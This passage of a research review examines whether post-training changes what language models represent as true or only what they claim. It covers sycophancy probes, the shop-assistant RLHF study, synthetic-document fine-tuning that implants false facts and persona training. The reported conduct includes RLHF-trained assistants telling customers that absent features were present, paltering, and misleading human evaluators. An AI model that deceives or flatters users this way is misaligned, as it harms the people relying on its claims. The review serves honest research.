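Pandey (2026) argues in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* that chat models recognise a user's error through the same components that recognise any false statement. The prompts have the form "I believe the answer to [a trivia question] is [an answer]. Am I correct?" Pandey reads the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model replies. The resulting direction therefore indicates whether the user is wrong, whereas Ying and colleagues' probes read the model's own answer.

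Pandey ranked attention heads by how much their output differed between cases where the user was correct and cases where the user was mistaken, then ranked them again using isolated true and false statements. In twelve models, between 40% and 87% of the top heads appeared in both rankings. A probe trained on users' errors also separated false statements from true ones, with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models but only 0.61 in a small Qwen model.

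The overlap largely survived training that made models less sycophantic. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B have the same base weights but different post-training. Pandey trained the other two models in the table using DPO on pairs of replies, where the preferred reply truthfully told the user whether they were right.

| Change in training | Sycophancy before | Sycophancy after | Measure of overlap | Overlap before | Overlap after |
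| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B to Llama 3.3 70B | 39% | 3.5% | Shared heads among the top 72 | 57 | 51 |
| DPO on Mistral 7B Instruct | 28% | 2% | AUROC of transferred probe | 0.844 | 0.836 |
| DPO on Gemma 2 2B chat | 52% | 28% | AUROC of transferred probe | 0.674 | 0.648 |

These results suggest that training can make a model much less willing to agree with falsehoods while hardly changing how it detects them. But the table only compares chat models with each other, and the DPO was light, using 1,000 training pairs and updating only small additions to the attention layers. Pandey has less evidence about base models. In one small Qwen base model, 7 of the top 15 heads coincided, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. The same heads can also write in new directions, so their persistence does not rule out the kind of reorganisation Ying and colleagues propose.

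Silencing the shared heads in the Gemma model raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging isolated statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. Pandey takes this to mean that the heads control deference rather than knowledge. In Qwen3-8B, however, silencing the shared heads made the model agree with mistaken users much less often. Its accuracy at judging statements was no better than guessing, at 50% both before and after, so it isn't evidence that the model kept any knowledge.

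Pandey argues that transfer was weak in Ying and colleagues' chat models because of their method, since probes trained on whole activations pick up details specific to one task. That can't be the full explanation, because an appendix describes the probe that scored 0.83 as an ordinary logistic regression on whole activations. A simpler explanation is that the two papers measured different things. A chat model could represent the user's claim as false and then represent its own agreeable reply in a way that a fact probe doesn't classify as false.

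*Belief Without Justification* reports that sycophancy in ten of eleven instruct models depended on the dominant directions of a single weight matrix, and that weakening them cut sycophancy by 31 to 77 percentage points. This looks more like a change in what models say than in what they represent as true. But because the result concerns instruct models, it doesn't establish that post-training created the mechanism, which may be older. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models often shift towards an asserted answer whether or not the prompt presents it as the user's belief. Removing a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy also made models worse at accepting corrections from reliable sources. Base models also need to use information from their context, and post-training may simply have given more weight to the user's part of it.

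### Why the general direction steers badly

Ying and colleagues tested whether their directions affect the answers of Llama 8B to 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

before and after adding a direction at layer 15. On average, the domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 and the domain-general direction lowered it by 0.07. In terms of odds, these are changes of about 5% and 7%. The general direction made both answers more probable, but it helped the wrong one more.

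Marks and Tegmark, and later Du and colleagues, obtained far larger effects when they steered models on simple statements. This may be partly because pushing an activation towards "true" can directly change a TRUE or FALSE label. A question about a person's name gives the model no statement to judge, and the same vector doesn't specify which name is correct. Another reason, Ying and colleagues suggest, is that their general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one.

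The small effect is therefore weak evidence that models don't use the domain-general direction when they judge claims. Steering with this direction while the model labels simple statements, or while it decides whether to accept a user's false belief, would be more informative.

### When the user asserts a misconception

Suppose a user says they are a doctor and believe that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Their profession may not matter much, since *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that a stated opinion triggers sycophancy whatever expertise the user claims. If the chat model agrees, its reply does not show that it encodes the statement about arthritis as true. Applying a fact probe to the reply wouldn't settle the question either, because such probes did little better than chance on sycophantic answers.

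A reading at the end of the user's message, as in Pandey's experiments, could show whether the model registers an error before it replies. But Pandey used trivia questions, and far fewer people write that the capital of Australia is Sydney than repeat a popular myth. A model might register a trivia error clearly and a popular myth only faintly, or not at all.

Uncertainty also makes models more likely to adopt a user's answer. Llama 3.3 70B changed its answer to match the user in 8.5% of cases, and did so less often when it was initially confident. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) found that when a model's initial answer was uncertain, a user's false belief often led it to give the same wrong answer. With reasoning enabled, this happened in 56.1% of such cases for Qwen and 39.8% for ByteDance's Doubao.

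A chat model that denies the knuckle claim when asked neutrally but accepts it from a user might therefore encode the claim as close to the boundary between true and false, or it might encode it as firmly false and defer anyway. Resistance to the user's claim is just as ambiguous, because Llama 3.3 became far less sycophantic than Llama 3.1 while most of the attention heads that detect errors stayed the same.

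## Reinforcement learning that loosens the link between belief and claim

When a chat model agrees with a mistaken user, it is hard to tell whether the model had the right answer, because the relevant fact is stored in its parameters. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by putting the facts in the prompt. It then measures how further training changes what the model claims about those facts and what it seems to believe about them. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without regard to whether it is true. Lying differs because the speaker has to keep track of the truth in order to contradict it.

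### The shop assistant

In each scenario, the model is the assistant of an online shop that offers three versions of a product, such as a television. The prompt gives the assistant notes on eight attributes of each version. The customer sees only the prices and needs one particular feature. Liang and colleagues made three variants of each of 1,200 scenarios by changing the note about the cheapest product. The note says that the product has the feature, says that it lacks it, or leaves the feature unspecified. They chose the cheapest product because customers are happiest when they get the feature at the lowest price, so an honest answer about that product is the most likely to disappoint.

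The trained models came from an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer. It read conversations with the assistants of two shops and chose the more satisfactory service, without being told whether the products really had the feature. The researchers used 10,000 of these choices to train the assistant, either with DPO or with a reward model (a network that learns to predict the choices) and a reinforcement learning algorithm. Both papers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although the choices came from a model.

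In one example, the customer wanted a television with 8K resolution. The notes listed two that had it, at $1,860 and $1,438, and a third, at $1,010, whose resolution was unspecified. After training for immediate satisfaction, Llama 2 recommended the third and said it had 8K resolution. The simulated customer bought it.

*Machine Bullshit* compares these models with what it calls the "base LLM", which is Llama-2-7b or Llama-3-8b before the shop training. Neither paper says whether this is Meta's pre-trained network or its chat version. It was probably the chat version, since its replies before the shop training already begin with phrases like "I'd be happy to help you with that". If so, the experiment measures the effect of further post-training on a chat model, not the effect of turning a base model into a chat model.

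### What the assistant told customers

A judge model read each reply and classified what it said about the feature. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B.

| Note about the feature | Says present, before | Says present, after | Says uncertain, before | Says uncertain, after | Says absent, before | Says absent, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 8.8% | 1.0% | 3.7% | 1.2% |
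| Unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% | 62.3% | 9.7% | 16.8% | 5.8% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 26.3% | 6.3% | 61.9% | 25.8% |

Llama 2 7B changed in much the same way. Its share of positive claims rose from 22.3% to 79.1% when the feature was unspecified and from 18.8% to 70.9% when it was absent.

To summarise how closely the claims followed the notes, Liang and colleagues used Cramér's V:

V = √[χ² / (n(k − 1))]

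Here n is the number of replies, and k is the smaller of the row and column counts in the table of notes against claims (both are 3). The χ² statistic measures how far the counts in that table differ from those expected if notes and claims were unrelated. V is 0 when the note makes no difference to the claim and 1 when the note fully determines it. V fell from 0.575 to 0.269, a change of −0.306 (95% confidence interval −0.334 to −0.278). These values match the Llama 3 table. The same calculation for Llama 2 gives a fall from about 0.43 to 0.21.

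A general push towards positive claims could account for most of the fall in V, so the fall does not show that the model lost track of the notes. Suppose training had only multiplied the odds of a positive claim by 15, regardless of the note. The 87.5%, 20.9% and 11.8% in the table would become 99%, 80% and 67%, which is close to the real figures, and V would fall to about 0.30. In Jain and colleagues' terms, f would return the note's content and g would add a constant preference for positive claims, which is about as simple as a wrapper can be. The fit is only suggestive, because a change in how the model encodes the notes could produce similar percentages.

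The trained model's claims still depended partly on the notes. It was much more likely to say that a feature was present when the note supported this. When it said that a feature was absent, it was right 79% of the time, compared with 75% before training.

### Belief as a multiple-choice probability

To estimate what the model believed, Liang and colleagues asked it whether the product had the feature and told it to answer 1 for yes or 2 for no. They took the probability of the first token of the answer as the belief, p, a number between 0 and 1. They then compared p with the claim y, which is 1 if the assistant said the feature was present and 0 if not, in what they call the Bullshit Index:

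BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

The correlation r is close to 1 if the model claims what it believes and close to −1 if it systematically claims the opposite. The index is near 0 in both cases and near 1 when the claims have little to do with the beliefs. The shop training raised the index by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355).

The index can rise without any change in belief. In an invented example, p is 0.9 for five products and 0.1 for five others. If the assistant claims that only the first five have the feature, the index is 0. If it then claims that four of the others have it too, the index rises to 0.67, although no p has changed.

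The index is also hard to interpret when beliefs barely vary. A separate test of GPT-4o included only scenarios whose prompts stated a drawback of the product, and p was the model's belief in that drawback. A model that read the prompts correctly would have had a high p nearly every time, leaving little variation for its claims to correlate with. GPT-4o's score of 0.987, which would otherwise suggest almost complete indifference to the truth, may therefore reflect how little p varied.

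Liang and colleagues group the scenarios by p and show how often the model made a positive claim in each group. Training raised this frequency substantially, especially where p was low. The paper does not report the average belief for each kind of note, so the table has no belief figures to match its claims.

### Uncommitted to the truth or confused about it

*Machine Bullshit* concludes that the model became uncommitted to reporting the truth more than it became confused about it. The paper qualifies this explanation with "appears", but its website does not.

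The results by belief group support part of this. When p was equally low before and after training, the trained model still claimed the feature more often, so a change in p can't explain the whole increase. But p may have changed too. If training had raised it from 0.1 to 0.6 for some products that lacked the feature, those products would have moved to a higher group. Reporting the average p for each kind of note, before and after training, would show whether p changed.

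A more basic problem is that p is an output. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* points out that a model asked about its beliefs may hallucinate or lie, and probably does not answer by inspecting its own internal encodings. The multiple-choice question could mislead in either direction. If training made the model more likely to say yes to anything, p would rise and the model would look confused even if its encoding of the notes had stayed the same. The model might also answer correctly by rereading the note, even though its activations had encoded the feature as present while it was writing to the customer. It would then look indifferent when it had been confused.

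Results for the unspecified features are also hard to interpret because the belief question has no option for "don't know", whereas the judge could classify a claim as uncertain. A p of 0.5 might mean that the model has registered that the information is missing, and a p of 0.1 might be a reasonable guess that a cheap television lacks an expensive feature.

"Not confused" is also easy to achieve when the answer is written in the prompt. The model would become confused about a note saying "No HDR" only if it got worse at reading the note, and training on shop conversations is unlikely to cause that. The knuckle claim comes with no such note, so the model has to rely on associations stored in its parameters, which post-training adjusts.

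*RLHS* also tested its trained models on common misconceptions, using a version of TruthfulQA with two possible answers to each question. A model was counted as correct if it gave the truthful answer the higher probability. The paper reports that training for immediate satisfaction reduced performance on this and two other benchmarks, even though the training data contained only shopping conversations. On a yes-or-no task with questions from one of the other benchmarks, HaluEval, models judge whether an answer is hallucinated, and Llama 3 8B fell from 57% to 50%.

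TruthfulQA accuracy in this format is a multiple-choice probability, just as p is. If p measures belief, then the TruthfulQA result is evidence that the training also changed some beliefs about popular myths. The training may instead have affected only how the models answer multiple-choice questions, but then p is unreliable for the same reason.

Some of the misleading replies suggest that the model still represented the notes correctly. Asked for a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, the trained Llama 3 recommended the cheapest one, whose filter type was unspecified. It said that this vacuum "may" meet the requirement and then praised its bagless design. If the model had represented the vacuum as having a HEPA filter, it would have had no need to hedge. Liang and colleagues call this paltering, meaning the use of true statements to mislead, and found much more of it after training. They counted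 cases using a judge model that matched the majority of human raters on only 70% of paltering cases, and the raters hardly agreed with one another.

### What a probe would add

Researchers could use a probe to check the encoding without asking the model a question. They could train the probe on the starting checkpoint to separate products with the feature from those without it, then apply it unchanged to the RLHF checkpoint. Reading the activation at the end of the customer's question would be better than reading it at the note, where a probe could succeed just by detecting the word "no".

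If the probe's scores for each kind of note stayed the same while the claims changed, that would be good evidence that training had altered only the readout. The unspecified features would be the most interesting to follow. If their scores moved towards the "present" side, the model would have started to treat missing information as a sign that the feature is present, which is a form of confusion. The probe's training data should include examples in which the assistant is told to misstate the notes, like the opposite-day examples that Lampinen and colleagues used, so that the probe learns to detect the fact and not the claim the assistant is about to make.

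Patching could then help locate the change. Researchers could insert the starting model's activations from the end of the question into the trained model. If the trained model still claimed that an absent feature was present, the cause would probably lie in later computation.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, then applied reinforcement learning with a reward based on human evaluations of such arguments. The model hardly became more accurate, but people with three minutes to check an answer accepted 65.1% of the wrong ones, up from 41.0%. Wen and colleagues also tried a probing method that had detected deliberately planted flaws in another model's programs almost perfectly (AUROC 0.993), but it did no better than chance at detecting the misleading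 outputs that RLHF had produced.

This doesn't contradict the conclusion of *Machine Bullshit*. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, so the model may often have misunderstood them and argued sincerely for a wrong answer. In those cases there would have been no deliberate flaws for a probe to detect. The shop scenarios can better separate indifference from confusion because the prompt states the relevant fact in a few words.

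### A wrapper in the wrong direction

The shop training made the models more likely to assert something their own notes contradicted, whereas developers hope post-training will stop a model from asserting false claims. The models' multiple-choice answers suggest that they often still had the right information. If the encoding of the notes survived, the training made the models less truthful by changing the readout.

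That would support the wrapper account in one respect, because it would show that training on preferences can separate what a model claims from what it encodes. It would also mean that a wrapper has no built-in tendency towards truth. Whether training makes the model's claims more or less truthful depends on the feedback. In another version of the training, the simulated customer judged the service after finding out whether the product had the feature, and the resulting assistants were much more honest. For the two versions of Llama 3, *RLHS* reports regret rates among human participants of 64% with the assistant trained on immediate satisfaction and 23% with the other.

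A chat model could learn to deny the knuckle claim through the same kind of process, if the people or models rating its replies preferred denials. But a crude rule could work in the shop experiment, because saying yes tended to please the customer whatever the notes said. A rule for denying misconceptions would have to leave ordinary facts alone. The experiment also gives no reason to think that a model already encodes popular myths as false in the way the notes marked a feature as absent.

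## Training a model to believe false facts

The shop experiment put its facts in the prompt, so it couldn't show whether further training can change how a network encodes a claim stored in its parameters. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make such a change by training a chat model on false claims, for example that professional bakers preheat their ovens to 450°F for cakes (350°F is usual). They then tested whether the model treated these claims like things it had learned in pre-training. If such deliberate training could never move a false claim to the true side, ordinary post-training would be unlikely to move the knuckle claim to the false side.

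### Documents from a world where the claim is true

The method is called synthetic document fine-tuning. It starts from a "universe context", a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. For the claim that financial traders unconsciously favour prices that fit Fibonacci ratios, the context includes an invented discoverer, a brain-imaging study and a hedge fund that improved its predictions. A language model lists the types of document that such a world would contain, such as news articles and textbooks, then proposes specific documents of each type, writes them and revises them. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, used a similar pipeline and asked for four kinds of document: some state the claim outright, some assume it as background, some mention it in passing, and some add supporting detail.

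Slocum and colleagues generated 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each for every claim. They trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to predict this text as if it were more pre-training data, usually with one claim per model. They mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages and started each synthetic document with a fixed tag that the model did not have to predict. Without these precautions, the model tended to bring up the claim when answering unrelated questions.

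They compared this with two other methods. The first was prompting, which leaves the parameters unchanged. They had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts for each claim and used the most effective one. The second was AlphaEdit, which edits the weights directly. It treats a feed-forward layer as a store that links subjects to objects, and changes the layer's weights so that, for example, "the optimal temperature for cake baking" leads to 450°F instead of 350°F. It restricts the change so that other stored facts should survive. AlphaEdit can make many edits at once, but each edit can express only a simple link between a subject and an object, so they had to break each universe context into single-sentence claims.

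They implanted 24 claims, which they grouped by how plausible the model was likely to find them:

| Group | Number of claims | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Events after the model's training data ends | 5 | President Trump abandoned his April 2025 tariff plan within days |
| Events before the training data ends | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down the LIV tour in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehoods | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
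| Egregious falsehoods | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance |

### Using the claim and defending it

Slocum and colleagues define "belief depth" as how much a model treats an implanted claim like knowledge from pre-training. They test whether the model uses the claim in related reasoning, keeps it when challenged, and represents it like a true statement.

The tests of related reasoning ask about the claim indirectly. To test the cake claim, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, a practical task that depends on the baking temperature. They also asked about safety rules for bakery kitchens, a direct consequence of the claim, and for a rough estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. Another language model judged whether each response fitted the false claim or the truth.

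Both prompting and document training did well on these tests, although egregious claims appeared less often in the practical tasks. A model trained on the Fibonacci claim used the invented research to estimate the tuition revenue of graduate programmes. Direct editing usually failed, often implanting only one aspect of a claim.

The researchers used prompting and document training to implant the false claim that Kansas voters had approved, by 52% to 48%, an August 2022 amendment that would have removed abortion rights from the state constitution. Voters had actually rejected it. In one test, the system prompt told the model that it had just been "finetuned on something false" and should answer from common sense and first principles. The document-trained model still said that the amendment had passed, while the prompted model said that voters had defeated it.

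In another test, the researchers showed the model a passage containing the claim and asked what was false in it. In a third, a second model argued against the claim over four turns. Document-trained models usually maintained the claims, but prompted models often gave them up. More reasoning made little difference. When Qwen3-32B, trained on six of the claims, reasoned for up to about 1,200 tokens, it changed its position in at most 10% of its reasoning traces.

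Belief in the egregious claims was brittle. The model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Neither prompting nor document training worked well for the egregious claims when the model had to choose between the true and false universe contexts.

Models defer to authoritative text in their context whatever they encode, so giving up a claim doesn't show that a model held it only superficially. When a simulated web search returned the true account, document-trained models were much less likely to repeat the implanted claim. But when the search returned the false account, the original model accepted it to a similar degree for most types of claim, even though it had learned otherwise.

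*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) cautions that a document-trained model might still be playing a role, and that finding out whether it holds an implanted belief is much the same problem as finding out whether any model holds a belief. Slocum and colleagues tested for role-playing by telling the original model to pretend that the claims were true. It kept up the pretence well on direct questions but much less well when told to scrutinise its reasoning. It also dropped many of the claims when a wrong answer would cause harm, whereas the document-trained models kept the subtle ones and those about past events. Simple pretence therefore doesn't explain the results, but a sufficiently broad wrapper might.

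### Whether the claim has moved

Slocum and colleagues trained a truth probe on activations from layer 35 of the 70-billion-parameter model. The 200 training examples showed the assistant choosing the right or wrong category for something, such as classifying an airline as a company or an artist. They then applied the probe to questions about the implanted claims. For gravity, they wrote one reply choosing the inverse square law and another choosing the inverse cube law, and read the activation at the end of each. They counted a claim as implanted only if the probe classified the false answer as true and the true answer as false.

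Document training usually produced this reversal, except for the most egregious claims. The reversal is expected if an item has moved relative to ordinary facts, as in the third row of the table about knuckles. The researchers trained the probe on the edited model, so the direction could have turned as well.

Prompting also reversed the probe's output for most claims, and prompted models tended to abandon those claims under pressure. The probe may therefore have partly measured which answer the model was expected to give, as Lampinen and colleagues suspected their first probe did on "opposite day". In the multiple-choice training examples, the true answer was usually the one the model would choose. Adding the system prompt about false fine-tuning lowered the probe's scores more for prompted claims than for document-trained ones, which is some evidence that document training had a more lasting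 effect.

In a second test, the researchers looked for any direction that could still separate the implanted falsehoods from the truth. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B and also used 20 facts they had not trained the model on. They trained a probe on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. They included the implanted true claims so that the probe could not succeed just by detecting traces of the synthetic documents.

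This probe detected most of the false claims, but it missed three of the five about events before the training data ended and every claim about later events. The three misses on earlier events are better evidence, because the model's training data contradicted those claims, but after document training the probe could not distinguish them from true ones. For the later events, the original model had learned nothing that contradicted the claims and already rated many of the false versions as plausible.

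The probe may detect a claim even if the model no longer encodes it as false. Slocum and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to see which features their probe relied on. Some responded to conspiracy theories and false statements about geography, but others responded to hypothetical scenarios or to things being normal rather than surprising. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise far more often than web text did, so the probe may have responded to how the documents presented the claims.

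Sutradhar and Roger offer a check that doesn't depend on a truth probe. They fitted a "Jacobian lens" on the original model, which translates an activation hₗ from a middle layer into words:

word scores = W · norm(Jₗ hₗ)

Here Jₗ is a linear map that approximates how the activation at layer l affects the final layer, and "norm" and W are the model's last steps before it produces words. They then measured how strongly words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared while Qwen3-8B processed a response based on a false claim. After document training on one false claim, these words appeared about as rarely for that claim as for true ones, but they still appeared for other false claims. A general shift in the activations is therefore an unlikely explanation, since the change was specific to the trained claim and the lens still worked in the trained model.

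### Damage to other beliefs

Training on a single claim can also change how a model treats other claims. Sutradhar and Roger gave models the text "Is [name] real or fictional? It is" for 24 real and 24 fictional things, and measured the probability of "real" as the next word. Models trained on one false claim lost much of their ability to distinguish real things from fictional ones.

A small independent study suggests the same thing. Its author trained Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters on three egregiously false claims, then used a probe to estimate the probability each model assigned to various statements. In the smaller model, statements that the implanted claim made more likely rose in probability for all three claims, but some unrelated statements also changed. In the larger model, unrelated statements mostly stayed the same, and related statements rose for only one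 claim. Training also reduced the average gap in probability between ordinary true and false statements, from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78 in the larger model.

This study is a forum post with only 20 statements in most of its categories, and its probe was not very reliable. Before any training, the probe assigned a probability of 0.94 in the smaller model to the invented claim that astronomers had discovered a new dwarf planet in 2024. Training on mathematical reasoning reduced the gap to 0.75, so false documents may not have been the cause. A more useful result is the cosine similarity above 0.8 between truth directions from before and after training. If that also holds in larger models, document training changes how a model represents individual claims without changing the truth direction very much.

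Training a model on one subject also changes its activations on text about other subjects. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) used a similar training method, with 40,000 documents on each false claim. It found that the average difference between a model's activations on unrelated web text before and after training revealed the subject of the claim. Ordinary post-training covers thousands of subjects, so it probably leaves a weaker trace of each.

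### What makes a claim stick

Slocum and colleagues varied the training data to see which features of it mattered. They evaluated most variations using the models' answers rather than probes, so the results are indirect evidence about what the models represent as true.

Models usually began to accept the false claims after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents. The higher the log probability the original model gave the false answer on multiple-choice questions, the more the trained model tended to accept the claim, with r² values near 0.6 on most tests. The model's own rating of the claim's plausibility predicted this less well.

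The apparent authority of the people and institutions in the documents made no clear difference. Consistency with the universe context and clear statements of the claim mattered more. A notice at the top of every document saying it was synthetic and false weakened only the egregious claims. The original model could recognise these documents as false if asked, but training on them still implanted the more plausible claims.

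Telling the model to pretend had a much larger effect. The researchers trained it on dialogues whose system prompt said that the claim was false and that the model must act as if it were true. When they removed the prompt after training, the model no longer gave answers based on the claim, however plausible it was. The same instruction at the top of a document prevented belief in egregious claims but only weakened belief in others. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the dialogues changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. A model trained this way has learned to assert a claim in one context without accepting it elsewhere.

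### From documents to assistant dialogues

These results show that further training can change what a model represents as true, not only what it says, at least for claims that don't contradict basic knowledge. Ordinary post-training could therefore change how a model encodes a misconception, though whether it does probably depends on the training data.

Slocum and colleagues also generated conversations in which a user asks about baking standards and the assistant recommends 450°F. Training on both sides of these conversations worked as well as training on documents. Training only on the assistant's replies, which is the usual practice, was less effective. One possible reason is that the users' messages also took the claim for granted, so predicting them taught the model something about the world in which people wrote them. Another is that training on both sides gives the model more text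 to learn from. The researchers didn't separate these explanations.

The variety of the data may matter more than its format. In another experiment, Slocum and colleagues kept the number of training texts at 40,000 but changed how many prompts they used to generate them. At one extreme, all the texts were paraphrases of the universe context. Training on these worked about as well as training on varied documents when they asked the model about the claim directly, but much less well on tests of related reasoning. Post-training dialogues in which users ask whether cracking their knuckles causes arthritis and the assistant says no would be close to paraphrases of one another. A chat model trained on them could learn to answer that question correctly but still warn a patient with stiff hands about knuckle cracking.

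A typical post-training dataset also probably doesn't contain thousands of dialogues about knuckles. But correcting many common misconceptions may take less training than implanting the cake claim did. A base model's training data probably includes both the myth and articles debunking it, so the correct answer should already be fairly plausible to the model. Training towards that answer would then resemble implanting one of the more plausible claims. Slocum and colleagues did not test this. They taught falsehoods to a chat model, whereas post-training starts from a base model and usually rewards accuracy.

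Some evidence also contradicts the idea that documents always affect a model more deeply than dialogues do. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that training on liberal and conservative conversations affected how a model behaved on a practical task involving gender bias. Training on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed the model's sentiment on closely related questions, but not its behaviour on practical tasks. The two experiments differed in subject as well as format, and a political outlook probably affects more decisions than an opinion about the gig economy does. Still, a dialogue can teach a model how to behave without first changing a fact it encodes, and post-training could similarly teach an assistant to correct myths as a general habit. The belief-depth tests can help detect such habits, and later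 work applies them to trained personas.

An encoding can also depend on the context. Sutradhar and Roger trained a single model on documents about many false claims, each preceded by a tag containing the claim. They then put claims that had not appeared in training inside the tag. On simple questions, the share of answers that followed such a claim without citing the tag rose from 9% in the original model to 86% after training on 10,000 claims. With these new claims, the lens found no more words for falsity than with true claims. At the learning rate they chose, training did not make the model more likely to accept false claims without the tag. A chat model could similarly encode the knuckle claim as false in a dialogue with a user and as true when continuing a forum thread.

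## Historical personas and harmful advice compared

Slocum and colleagues trained models on particular false claims. Training a model to speak as a character could have a similar effect, because a character comes with beliefs. A model trained to speak as Charles Darwin in 1882 will say that light travels through the luminiferous aether, an invisible medium that physicists of the time thought filled space. *When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tests whether such training changes how a model encodes the character's claims or only leads the model to assert them, and compares it with training on harmful medical advice.

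Claims like the one about the aether resemble common misconceptions more closely than statements about cities do, because many people once believed them and wrote them down. But recent texts mostly present the aether as a discarded theory, while people still repeat the knuckle claim as true, so a model is more likely to have learned that the aether theory is wrong than that the knuckle claim is.

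### Falsehoods that Darwin would have accepted

The researchers chose ten historical figures, from Thucydides to Richard Nixon, and five generic characters, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote two sets of 120 statements on matching topics, all of them false today. The "era-believed" statements were mainstream in the persona's time, while the "era-false" statements are ones the persona would also have rejected. For Darwin, the claim about the aether is era-believed and the claim that the Sun orbits the Earth is era-false.

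Both sets of statements are false, so a general change in how a model treats falsehoods should affect them about equally. If the era-believed statements move further towards the true side than the era-false ones, the persona's beliefs are probably responsible. The contrast isn't perfect, because the era-false statements include myths that scholars had debunked by the persona's time as well as invented events. For example, many people in earlier periods had believed that the Sun orbits the Earth.

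Sturgeon and colleagues induced the personas in several ways. The lightest was a system prompt that named the character. For persona fine-tuning, they trained the model on 300 questions with in-character answers written by Claude Sonnet 4. They used the same questions for all 15 personas, such as which smell takes you back somewhere, so the questions could not be tailored to any one persona's outdated beliefs. They also used Open Character Training, a more thorough pipeline that Maiya and co-authors developed to shape an assistant's character through constitutional AI, in which written principles guide the training.

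A model can adopt a persona's identity without much else changing. In *Personascope*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues used four methods to make GPT-4.1 adopt the persona of the villain Voldemort, and all four versions introduced themselves as Voldemort. When each was asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version built from examples in the prompt refused to help, while the version built from a system prompt gave advice. These differences in behaviour don't show which version, if any, had changed how it encodes facts.

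Training on harmful advice produces emergent misalignment, which *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes as misaligned behaviour in unrelated contexts after fine-tuning on harmful examples from one domain. Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B on 7,049 examples of bad medical advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers to their open-ended questions from 0% to 6%. They tested the model on false statements in 13 categories, including denials of historical atrocities, praise for leaders responsible for them, conspiracy theories and errors about plain facts.

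### A scale from false to true

Raw probe scores from differently trained models are hard to compare, because training can shift or stretch the whole range. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore rescale each score s within its own model:

z = (s − m_false) / (m_true − m_false)

Here m_false and m_true are the mean scores of false and true reference statements, so a claim has a z of 0 if it scores like the average false statement and 1 if it scores like the average true one. Suppose the two means are −6 and 4 before training and −3 and 2 afterwards. A claim whose raw score rises from −2 to −1 has a z of 0.4 both before and after training, so it hasn't moved relative to the reference statements.

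The lift is the change in z for a set of false claims. For the personas, the researchers mainly report a "protection gap", which is the change for era-believed statements minus the change for era-false ones. This gap can be positive even when no claim's score has risen. On the raw scale at layer 30, persona fine-tuning lowered the average era-believed score by 0.07 and the average era-false score by 1.67, so the gap of 1.60 came almost entirely from the fall in the era-false statements. Simple true statements fell by 2.55, so the era-believed statements rose relative to them, although their own average fell slightly.

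### Three kinds of training on one model

The main results in the table are all for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct.

| Training | Change on the calibrated scale | Defends the claim when challenged | Reasons from the claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 (lift, era-believed statements) | 14.3% | 36.3% |
| Open Character Training | +0.124 (protection gap, layer 30) | 62.3% | 70.1% |
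| Harmful medical advice | +0.28 (lift, historical categories, layer 56) | 56% | 82% |

The protection gap measured by the probes was +0.124 for Open Character Training, only modestly larger than the +0.08 for persona fine-tuning at layer 30. This ordering is plausible, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the reference statements differed.

The choice of layer and the training recipe may also explain some of the difference between personas and harmful advice. When the researchers trained Llama to speak as Ada Lovelace, using the same recipe and number of examples as for harmful advice, her era-believed claims rose by 0.17 at layer 56. Harmful advice still had the larger effect in this comparison, with a lift of 0.44. But it had produced a lift of only 0.28 in the main experiment with the same number of examples, which suggests that the exact size of these lifts is not very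 reliable.

Harmful medical advice had its largest effect on claims unrelated to medicine. Denials of historical atrocities rose by 0.29 and praise for the leaders responsible rose by 0.27, though both stayed on the false side. Conspiracy theories, such as the claim that the moon landing was staged in a Hollywood studio, rose by 0.16. They are the closest of the 13 categories to common misconceptions. In Qwen3-8B, however, they rose by only 0.02.

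Scores for plainly false statements, such as Paris being the capital of Germany, rose by 0.01 in Llama. The change is small partly because the calibration fixes the average score for ordinary falsehoods at 0 in both models. Scores for cynical statements about kindness, which the researchers had intended as another control, rose by 0.12.

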